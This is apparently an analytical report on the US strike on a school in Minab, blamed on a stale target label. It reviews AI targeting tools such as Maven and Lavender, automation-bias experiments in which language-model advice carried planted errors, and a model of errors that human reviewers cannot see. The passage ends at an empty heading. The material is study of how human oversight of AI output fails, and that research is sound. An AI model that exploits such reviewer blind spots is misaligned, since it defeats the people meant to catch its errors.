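Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that the missile almost certainly flew to the coordinates it was given. He had no inside knowledge, but the preliminary inquiry reached the same conclusion. He thought the main problem was how close the school stood to a military object. That closeness helps explain how the building got its label, but the label covered the school building itself, so the hit can't be explained as a near miss.

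Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and that it probably reflected ordinary human error in wartime. A week later, Albergotti reported in Semafor that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists. This account explains the false label well, and AI need not have been involved. Analysts entered the building in the database when it did belong to the base, and nobody added the 2019 observation.

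Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make such an error, since software can compare far more images and read far more public records than a human staff can. That may be right about a system assigned to do this work. But he also reports that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and much less for fixed sites already in its records. His argument is a good reason to build a system that makes these comparisons, but it is little help in judging whether the AI that Central Command used made the staff more or less careful.

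Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had become less careful because they relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, which they expected to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. This would help explain why so many reviewers accepted an old record, a question the March accounts had left open, but not why the record was out of date. The published summaries don't give the number of people who held this belief or establish that any of them handled the Minab target.

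Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to Hindustan Times. It added that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The reply does not contradict the complaint about over-reliance. If nobody had given Maven the job of finding stale records, the software could have worked as designed while officers wrongly counted on it to find them. It is not known where officers got the idea that it would. The blame would fall differently depending on whether it came from a sales demonstration, a training course or wishful thinking. After the strike Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets, but that doesn't prove that anyone had a duty to provide them earlier.

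CNN's report points to a different failure. If the target-development platform did display warnings about old data, officers received those warnings and bypassed them to move faster. Both failures could have occurred in the same headquarters, with junior staff trusting Maven to catch problems and senior officers overriding the alerts they received. Neither account explains what happened on its own, and only the unpublished report could show which failure mattered more for this building.

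The staff cuts removed a chance to catch the error, but that chance may have been small. Ten people reviewing more than 1,000 targets within days would have had over 100 each. They would have had to pick the riskiest ones, and a record that described a naval compound gave them no obvious reason to pick this one. But a civilian-harm team starts by asking who lives and works around a target, and someone checking that might have found the school's website in a few minutes.

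Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the search for an AI mistake is too narrow. It argues that AI could have contributed without creating the faulty intelligence, because it amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgements. This argument has some merit, since without software, staff might not have managed a thousand targets in days and would have had to leave some out. But an IRGC naval base would probably have stayed on the list, since Iran's navy was a top target of the campaign, and the Belgrade case shows that a slower process without AI can lead to a similar mistake.

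The explanations are therefore more compatible than the headlines suggest. The school would not have been a target without the false label, however hurried the staff were, but one effective check could still have saved it. "Human error" mainly refers to how the label survived, while over-reliance, haste and the staff cuts relate to the missing check. Only the claim that AI played no part conflicts with Bloomberg's account. The officials quoted in March called AI involvement unlikely but did not rule it out, and the formal investigation had barely begun by then.

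### Which checks took place?

On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified the target's accuracy. Public reporting supports only a partial answer.

| Check | Did it happen? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the database after the 2019 observation | No | The Decoder, from the Los Angeles Times |
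| Updating old DIA data with newer imagery | Apparently not; the reason is unknown | Barnes and colleagues |
| Vetting by the intelligence agencies | Unknown | The Decoder, from the Los Angeles Times |
| Re-vetting after the warnings about old data | No, commanders bypassed the warnings | Cohen |
| A last human look 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Usual practice; details for Minab unknown | Albergotti |
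| Computer comparison of old and new images | Unknown | Albergotti |
| Search of websites and business listings | Unknown; if anyone found the school, it did not reach the database | Albergotti |
| Review by lawyers and commanders | Yes, and the error survived | The New Indian Express, from Bloomberg |
| Review by the civilian-harm team | No | The New Indian Express, from Bloomberg |

The reviews that officials say took place were by lawyers and commanders, who worked largely from what earlier staff had given them. A fresh photograph, the 2019 note or the school's website would have provided evidence from outside the old record. No public account shows that any of these reached the people who approved the strike.

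An especially important unknown is whether the agencies vetted the compound. Vetting is optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. If Central Command skipped it, the fault lies with a decision about how much time to spend. If the agencies vetted the compound and confirmed it, they repeated the mistake even though they had the means to discover it, and making vetting compulsory would not by itself have protected the school.

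The image comparison also depended on an earlier step. According to Albergotti, reviewers who notice an anomaly in the last day or two normally send the target for analysis by computer vision, which can compare satellite pictures in fine detail. So reviewers would have used the tool best suited to finding a new wall only after they had become suspicious.

According to Barnes and colleagues, Central Command's officers were supposed to check what the DIA sent them, but people sometimes fail to do so in the opening days of a war. Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told Newswav that nobody had gone back to check whether the place was still a military target or whether civilians were inside. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

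### Inquiries without a published report

The military ordinarily reviews a strike in three stages, a procedure called battle damage assessment. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit its target. Three sources told Cohen that these stages were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July.

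Officials disagree about why. One told CNN that a separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the case needed investigators with no connection to the agencies involved. That concern is reasonable, since the DIA would have been reviewing a strike based on its own label. A source replied that both could have gone ahead at the same time, and described the Pentagon as being "in damage control". A year earlier, a DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claims about the damage to Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job.

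The separate investigation began in March under Army Regulation 15-6, which governs fact-finding inquiries ordered by a commander. A general outside the chain of command of those involved leads it, according to Lawfare. An official told NPR that the plan was to interview everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026). Lawmakers say that the general submitted a first version in April. Central Command has held it since and allows only a handful of officers to see the interview findings, so commanders who were still launching strikes could not learn from it.

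Outside bodies reached conclusions sooner. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued on 12 March that the preliminary findings already showed a violation of the laws of war, because the military had clearly not taken all feasible precautions. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which was then only beginning its work, later reported to the Human Rights Council that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The report covers Minab and a second strike, in which tungsten pellets killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd, as Hindustan Times reports. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the finding is not binding, though prosecutors could use the evidence later.

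The US government has said little in public about what happened. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has repeatedly referred questions to the investigation. Trump said in June that "mistakes are made." In July, he said that old intelligence or an American error was possible, but that he doubted there could be a conclusive report. Scahill told NPR in an interview broadcast in October that the government had announced no compensation for the families.

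By mid-October the Pentagon still had not released the report. Officials described it as nearly complete for several months. But Bloomberg's sources said, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that Hegseth's advisers had told some staff it would not be published until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was ongoing.

Congress is trying to use the annual defence bill to make the Pentagon hand over its investigation of the strike. The House Armed Services Committee's version includes a clause, introduced by Representative Sara Jacobs, that would require the Pentagon to send the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The clause would not require the Pentagon to publish the report, and the 30 days would start only when the Pentagon declares the investigation complete. The Senate's draft also seeks the release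 of this and other civilian-harm investigations, and negotiators were still working on a common text in October.

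## How well do people catch errors in AI output?

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the researchers then gave them advice said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. The researchers describe the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

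### Friendly or hostile?

Participants identified each aircraft by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a person, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in training, and whether its advice was right.

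The researchers looked for automation bias only in the five easier rounds, because the picture in the harder ones did not show enough to prove the advice wrong. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, members of the public switched to the wrong answer about 18 percent of the time and cadets about 8 percent, after adjustment for other differences between the groups. The paper also reports raw rates of 9.0 and 3.9 percent, which are lower because they include rounds in which the AI was right.

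The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the public. Each round had two possible answers, so the public did little better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to reject advice. But the gap between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

Kahn and her co-authors suspect that West Point's training explains the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets knew much more about AI than the public, but in the adjusted analysis people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The academy also selects its students, and the two groups took the survey three years apart. Only 45 percent of invited cadets took part, for a tiny amount of course credit, and they may have been more conscientious than those who declined.

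The public sample came from an older and much larger experiment, in which Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) gave the same task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The predicted rate of switching to an AI's answer was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

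The top end of the curve depends on few people. Only 25 participants answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly, and three quarters of all participants scored below about 0.3 on a background scale from 0 to 1. Switching can also correct a wrong answer, so the fall to 16 percent could include some people who ignored good advice.

In both experiments, people paid attention to how the researchers described the adviser. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that it had been extensively tested. Kahn and her co-authors count this in the cadets' favour, and it would be sensible to trust a real system more if it had been tested. But in the experiment the researchers assigned correct and incorrect advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. The cadets were responding to a label, as an officer might respond to a target folder marked as validated.

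### Following, missing and rejecting

Automation bias takes two forms: errors of commission, in which a person follows a system's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the system did not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that search software for security flaws, borrows these terms from research on human operators.

An officer makes an error of commission by accepting the description of the furniture maker's shed as an "active repair workshop", and an error of omission by assuming that the database entry must be recent because no warning appeared. Some Central Command staff reportedly believed that Maven would flag old intelligence, a belief that would lead to errors of omission.

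Participants in the aircraft task could only make errors of commission. They could revise an answer only if they received advice, so the researchers could not observe what people do when a system gives none. The best experimental evidence on military users therefore does not cover errors of omission, the form of automation bias that seems closer to the Minab case.

People can also trust a system too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which people trusted a system too much. Failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed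 to three deaths, and the units' established practice was to rely on the automated settings.

The West Point paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure is probably much too high. The researchers counted advice as followed only when a participant changed an answer, and their totals appear to include every easier round with AI advice. (The public group had 702 people with five rounds each. If about 45 percent of those rounds had AI advice, the total would be roughly 1,580, close to the paper's 1,592.) A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer when the AI agreed would then be counted as rejecting correct advice. If about half the advice was correct, the cadets would have rejected almost nine correct recommendations in ten, which is hard to believe.

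The researchers caution that people who kept their answer may have been confident in it rather than distrustful of the AI. But plenty of other evidence supports algorithm aversion. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that roughly 75 percent of studies on the topic find it and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. False alarms are a common cause of this aversion, according to *Trusting the Tool*.

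Efforts to stop people from trusting a system too much can also lead them to reject its correct output. Staff who are told to be more sceptical may stop following bad advice, but they may also dismiss a correct warning that a building is a school.

### Reliable systems and rare errors

Reviewers may become worse at catching a system's errors as the system improves. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A person who has checked fifty correct outputs in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and less reason to spend time checking it.

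People also miss things because they are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed a larger share of the targets they were looking for as those targets became less common. When 10 percent of the items were targets, the average annotator missed 51.1 percent of them. That figure doesn't carry over to people reviewing an AI's conclusions, because the annotators were labelling data, but someone reviewing a good system is also looking for uncommon errors.

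In a made-up example, one system is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and its reviewers catch 8 of the errors, so 2 get through. A better system is wrong in only 2 cases out of 100, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch 1, so 1 gets through. The better system is still safer, but a planner who assumed that its reviewers would still catch 80 percent of errors would expect only 0.4 per 100 cases to get through, less than half the real number. Because these reviewers correct only one case in 100, an organisation under pressure to save time may also question whether it needs them.

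Most experiments plant far more errors than a useful system would make, because a test with one error in a thousand cases would need a very large number of participants. Half or a third of the advice may be wrong. Participants who notice the high error rate may become suspicious, in which case the experiments underestimate how many errors people would miss in ordinary work.

### Doctors with bad advice

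Some of the largest effects come from a study of radiologists that did not use a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the accuracy of very experienced readers still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

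In another simulated study, 223 health professionals did better with correct AI advice, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without any. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, says correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold. The researchers presumably measured odds, since a probability above 10 percent can't rise tenfold.

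Researchers have since repeated this kind of test with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unaltered, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

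Physicians given the unaltered AI advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those given the faulty advice. The adjusted difference was 14 points. Since the faulty advice contained errors in only half the cases, the loss on those cases may have been about twice as large. Consulting the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of participants in both groups did so.

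ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters less here than in a test of the model's own accuracy, because the researchers wrote the errors. A bigger limitation is that every physician had access to AI advice, so the trial can't establish whether faulty advice was worse than none. The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training prevented some mistakes, though the training clearly didn't prevent all of them.

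### Checking what AI has written

A doctor can check a diagnosis against the symptoms at hand, but the reader of a summary has to compare it with the source, which takes much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

Doctors who use AI to draft replies to patients face a similar problem on a smaller scale. A team led by Biro planted errors in AI-drafted replies and asked primary-care physicians to review them. The physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to the summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Most sent the replies without correcting the errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians caught harmful omissions at about the same rate as false statements. This is mildly encouraging because omissions should be harder to notice,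 but both rates were poor.

Fox's team studies AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the doctor's note. In three audits they cite, omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of all errors in such notes. In their own test of three commercial products, 31 percent of 565 notes contained at least one verified failure. Two of the products produced notes that described physical examinations when the consultation was a telephone call.

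A doctor who reads such a note can catch that mistake at once because she remembers that she was on the telephone and examined nobody. An intelligence officer who reads a summary of reports about a port has usually not been there, and has to open the reports to find the same kind of error.

Replacing an AI summary with a human one would not remove the need to check it. Fox and co-workers compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. They found at least one material discrepancy in every note, and an average of 7 to 11 depending on the collection. Their standard was strict, since a good short note leaves things out on purpose.

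People may not use a source even when it is on their screen. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which people worked on a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. One half of the screen showed the task material, and the other half had a language model and a search engine. The researchers planted plausible falsehoods in the model's answers and measured how many ended up in the finished work.

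*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes differences in how its 77 participants worked. Those who avoided the falsehoods read the task carefully and moved through the material in small steps. Those who relied on the model too much often skipped the reading and copied whole paragraphs. Some accepted a falsehood even after hesitating over it. The study doesn't establish that careful reading helped them avoid the falsehoods, because careful readers may have known more. A supervisor could still look for the same habits in an office.

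Checking every item works poorly when there are too many to check. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 specialists in psychology and computer science to review an AI's grades for 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many went through the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI tended to go wrong, or to concentrate on borderline cases. These are the participants' impressions, not a count of the errors they caught. Concentrating on borderline cases can also miss problems that don't look borderline, such as the old record of the shed.

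Face-recognition software searches a database and returns a short list of the faces most similar to the one in a photograph, from which an officer picks one or none. If the person in the photograph is not in the database, every face on the list is wrong, but all of them look plausible because the software selected them for their resemblance. An experiment in which the right face is always on the list would measure how well people pick it out, but not whether they can tell when every face is wrong. The same applies to an analyst with a ranked list of possible targets.

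### Which remedies help?

Training is the easiest remedy for armed forces to order. The West Point result is compatible with a large benefit from training, but the researchers did not assign anyone to be trained, and knowledge of AI did not predict fewer errors. The physicians in Pakistan had training and still followed bad advice. Long experience with the task made a substantial difference among the radiologists. An intelligence analyst may therefore gain more from years of looking at satellite pictures than from a course on how AI works, though no experiment described here compares the two.

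Telling people that a system makes mistakes seems to do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a randomised trial in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" failed. Like a general alert about old target data, the warning doesn't identify which items need checking.

More specific information works better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

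The gain is useful, but the interval is wide, and the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could have caused it. The score was an average of ratings by three language models from different developers, not ChatGPT's own confidence in its answer. The physicians therefore benefited from a second check, and a traffic light that wrongly showed green might have made them less careful.

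Explanations of an AI's reasoning can help reviewers spot flaws, but they can also increase over-reliance, according to the research that *Trusting the Tool* reviews. They reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. In the example of the shed, a link to the dated database entry would make checking easy, because an officer could see within seconds that the record was eight years old. A paragraph on why lorries in a yard suggest a repair workshop would sound helpful but give him nothing more to check.

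Another method is to make people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Studies have found that this also reduces over-reliance, but everyone in the aircraft experiments gave an answer first and some still switched to the wrong one. The method also works only if people have enough information to form their own judgment. An analyst who looked at a recent picture of the Minab site before reading its label might have described a school with a sports field, but one who started with only a code and coordinates would have had no opinion to compare with the AI's.

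There is less evidence on accountability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. Whether accountability reduces or increases the bias probably depends on what people have to answer for. An officer who must explain how she confirmed a target has a reason to look at the evidence, but if her superiors only ask why she disagreed with the system, agreeing is safer for her career.

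Of these remedies, combining a benchmark figure with a traffic light has the clearest measured benefit for people using a language model. Its 7.6-point gain is about half the 14 points lost to planted errors in Pakistan, but the two trials used different models and participants, so this doesn't show that the remedy would repair half the damage. None of the remedies is close to perfect, so an organisation that relies on human review should expect reviewers to miss some errors.

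### When do people and AI do better together?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes catching an AI's errors from what it calls synergy, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Synergy is harder because the person must correct the bad outputs without spoiling the good ones.

Early trials did not find that people working with a language model did better than either alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some physicians access to a language model and others only conventional resources. Access did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, although the model by itself did better than they did. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, quoted in Medical Economics, also found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the better of the two.

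Later results are somewhat better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance when patient information arrived in stages. It also cites work suggesting larger benefits when physicians receive training or when the AI is deliberately built into their workflow. In the nine-country experiment, participants who had done badly during practice made better use of the AI's advice if they knew more about AI. When the advice mattered, the share who used it correctly rose from around 50 to nearly 70 percent.

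A person and an AI working together can be less accurate than the better of the two. Suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the person 70 percent. If the person overrules the AI at random, their joint accuracy will fall between those figures. They can do better than 90 percent only if the person can tell which of the AI's answers are likely to be wrong. This usually requires information the AI lacks or a better grasp of some particular kind of case. For example, a planner who knows the streets of Minab could improve the results of even a very accurate system.

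Average accuracy is also a poor measure of whether human review is worthwhile in targeting, because it counts a delayed strike on a real barracks and a strike on a school as one mistake each. A reviewer who wrongly delays several lawful strikes but stops one attack on a school would lower the average while preventing the more serious error. The commander would have to decide how many delays are acceptable, which none of the medical trials can establish.

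### From a survey to a targeting staff

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft in practice, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. The West Point results count against that assumption, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Serving officers may also differ from cadets. Kahn and her co-authors recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers.

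The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, so it can't show what happens to people who use the same system every day for a year. They may learn its weaknesses, or they may lose skills they no longer practise, as researchers have found among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI. The cadets also knew that no aircraft would crash if they were wrong. Real danger could make people more careful, but the Vincennes crew still made their mistake in circumstances that no survey could reproduce.

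In the easier rounds, participants could also see everything they needed, because the answer depended on three visible features and a guide to what they meant. An officer checking how a building is used may have to find the evidence before he can judge it. The experiments measure how well people use evidence against the AI's advice when they already have it, which is easier.

Most importantly, participants worked alone, whereas a proposed target passes through analysts, lawyers and a commander, any of whom can stop it by objecting. If five reviewers each independently missed half of all errors, only about 3 percent would get past all five. But reviewers who read the same folder don't make independent mistakes, and each may assume that an earlier reviewer has checked the facts. In the study of annotators, combining several people's judgements usually improved accuracy, but it raised the miss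 rate for the rarest items, because most individuals were already missing them.

Kahn and colleagues propose laboratory experiments with whole teams, partly because an organisation could instruct its staff, through its procedures, to trust a system more than it deserves, and someone who follows those procedures is not showing a personal bias. A lawyer on the team could affect the result. An analyst might look at the pictures again if the lawyer asked "who uses this building now?", but not if the lawyer asked only whether a naval base is a lawful target. To test this, researchers would have to give a working staff some folders with out-of-date records, allow them to telephone other agencies and order new images, and count how many of those records the staff corrected.

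## Which errors stay hidden from a careful reviewer?

In such a test, staff could read every folder twice and still correct none of the old records if nothing in the folders showed the records' age. The experiments with cadets and doctors planted errors that an attentive person had some chance of noticing. But even a reviewer with no automation bias will miss a hidden error, because nothing in the material they are shown reveals it.

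The same error can be hidden from one person and visible to another. An officer whose screen shows only the shed's category can't tell how old the label is, but one who also sees the date of the entry can.

### A thousand targets and fifty errors

Let E be the number of wrong entries on a list of proposed targets and h the share of them that are hidden. Let d be the detection rate, Wolf's term for the rate at which a human operator catches a system's mistakes, applied here only to the errors that the material does reveal. Now suppose that k reviewers look at the same material. All the hidden errors get past them. Each reviewer misses a share 1 − d of the visible errors, so if their misses are independent, the share that all of them miss is (1 − d)^k. The expected number of errors left is:

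E[h + (1 − h)(1 − d)^k]

In a hypothetical list of 1,000 proposed targets, 50 are wrong. Forty of those errors are hidden, and each reviewer catches 80 percent of the 10 visible ones. An independent source (evidence that does not come from the same record, sensor or model) would expose 70 percent of the hidden errors.

| Who checks the list | Hidden errors left | Visible errors left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
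| One reviewer | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Two reviewers | 40 | 0.4 | 40.4 |
| Any number of reviewers | 40 | more than 0 | never below 40 |
| One reviewer and an independent source | 12 | 2 | 14 |

These figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on h. If only 5 of the 50 errors were hidden, one reviewer would leave 14 errors and two would leave 6.8, so the second reviewer would be well worth having.

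The last row is also somewhat optimistic, because it assumes that the staff correct every error the independent source exposes. If they overlooked a fifth of those as well, 19.6 errors would remain instead of 14. An independent source can also cast doubt on lawful targets. If it did so for 5 percent of the 950 correct entries, the staff would have 47 or 48 more cases to investigate. Wolf counts this among the military drawbacks of adding a human check, along with the extra time.

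A commander can't learn from the reviewers' results how many errors are hidden. The single reviewer in the example reports 8 errors, and anyone who knows that he catches 80 percent of the errors visible to him will conclude that there were 10. Comparing two reviewers leads to the same mistake. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. If two reviewers each find 8 errors and have 6.4 of them in common on average, the same method gives 8 × 8 / 6.4, or 10 errors in all. Because the reviewers agree so closely, the list looks almost clean, though it still contains 40 hidden errors.

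It is also generous to assume that reviewers miss errors independently. People who read the same folder after the same training tend to overlook the same things. If the correlation between two reviewers' misses were 0.5, they would leave 41.2 errors rather than 40.4. If they missed exactly the same errors, the second reviewer would catch nothing new and 42 would remain. Two people with different skills, such as an imagery specialist and a linguist, might do better than the formula predicts, but they couldn't get below 40 on this material.

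Rearranging the staff doesn't help much either, unless somebody gets new evidence. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024), a war crimes researcher, wants a firewall between the intelligence staff who develop targets and the operations staff who choose the weapons. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied that the two groups need to work closely together and that separating them would put civilians at greater risk. Both arguments have some merit, but separate and combined teams will face the same 40 hidden errors if they receive the same folder.

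### How errors become hidden

A single record often appears in several places. The old database entry for the shed may appear as a symbol on the map, a line in the target folder and a phrase in the language model's overview. An officer who compares all three finds that they agree, but they repeat the same entry and would agree whatever stood on the site. The stale record on the Minab school could have misled reviewers in this way, however carefully they compared their displays.

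Software that brings sources together can make it harder to notice where each item came from. CSIS describes how, before Maven, analysts consulted several disconnected systems, sometimes using printouts from terminals in different places. That arrangement isn't worth going back to, but analysts at least knew which terminal each printout had come from. A single map can preserve that knowledge only if its designers attach each item's origin and the user can view it.

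Repeated reports are more dangerous when someone counts them as corroboration. As Elliott understands it, Gospel, the Israeli army's tool for suggesting buildings as targets, detects when the same location recurs in reports about a particular militant. Those reports might be satellite images, telephone data or accounts from informants. The recurrence is good evidence if each source independently links the house to the militant. But an informant might name the house, someone might order a satellite image because of the tip, and an analyst might then label the image with what the informant had said. The file would then contain two reports identifying the house as the militant's, both based on the same informant's claim.

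Suppose an officer starts with even odds that a building is military, and a report of military use is four times as likely if the building is military as if it isn't. One report raises the probability to 80 percent. Three independent reports raise the odds to 64 to 1, a probability of more than 98 percent, but three copies of one report leave it at 80 percent. If the officer can't see where the three reports came from, he can't tell which probability applies.

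Summaries hide errors by dropping the words that would have raised a doubt. An analyst may have written that a shed was "probably still a workshop, not confirmed since 2018". A summary that calls it a workshop keeps the main point but gives the reader no reason to ask for a new photograph. If a second model summarises that summary, its source link may lead only to the first summary.

Ranking can hide contrary evidence without deleting it. If an officer searches for military activity around the port, a good search tool will put the database entry and the picture of the lorries near the top. The furniture maker's catalogue contains no military terms, so it appears hundreds of places lower, if at all. The tool has done what the officer asked, but evidence of civilian use usually looks irrelevant to a search for military use, and a busy reader stops after the first page.

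Errors can also stay hidden after the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that unreliable inferences may be invisible both when someone uses them and in later reports. If missiles hit the shed, the first assessment may record a destroyed workshop. The staff would count that report as a success in their statistics, and an analyst who later looked up the site would find what seemed to be a second source confirming the old label.

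### Lavender and the 20-second check

The most detailed public allegations about what reviewers could and couldn't catch concern Lavender, an Israeli system for finding suspected militants in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with the news site Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had worked with AI that generated targets. They said the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, looked for those characteristics in everyone else, and rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100.

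The officers said anyone with a high enough rating became a potential target. The system marked 37,000 people at its peak, but the number changed whenever the army moved the threshold. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold.

About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90 percent were right. The army then approved the system for general use, and officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had marked someone. Before a strike on a suspected junior militant, their only identity check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target because recognising a male voice doesn't take long.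 An estimate of civilian casualties followed separately.

Wolf uses the reports as an illustration without assuming they are true, and distinguishes two ways an operator can catch a false target. The operator can review the data the system has already used and ask whether the result looks right, or apply a feature the system has not used. Wolf treats the voice check as a new feature, so in principle it could catch errors that rereading the same data would miss. However, it could only catch cases where a woman was marked by mistake.

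B. gave a common example of a hidden error. A Hamas member gives his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, and the system mistakes the new user for the member. Because the new user is also male, the mistake passes the voice check. For men whom Lavender marked wrongly, the hidden share h was close to 1, so listening for 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds would not have helped B. do any better.

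The telephone may also have produced false corroboration. A book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, which describes such a system without naming Lavender, lists membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant among the features that can raise a rating. A man who took over a militant's telephone might inherit the group, the contacts and the pattern of calls. A well-designed model can allow for features that tend to occur together, but an officer who saw only a list of them might treat these three as independent evidence when they all came from one telephone.

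If 10 percent of 37,000 people were marked wrongly, that would be 3,700 people, but the true number could easily be different. The hand-checked sample tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also runs ministries and a police force, so an affiliated person did not necessarily belong to its military wing. One source said that the training data included civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives". A checker who used the same loose definition would have passed them as correct. B. added that when the army widened the definition, the machine began to mark police officers and civil defence staff. The share of civilians among the people marked may therefore have been higher than 10 percent.

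### The army's answer

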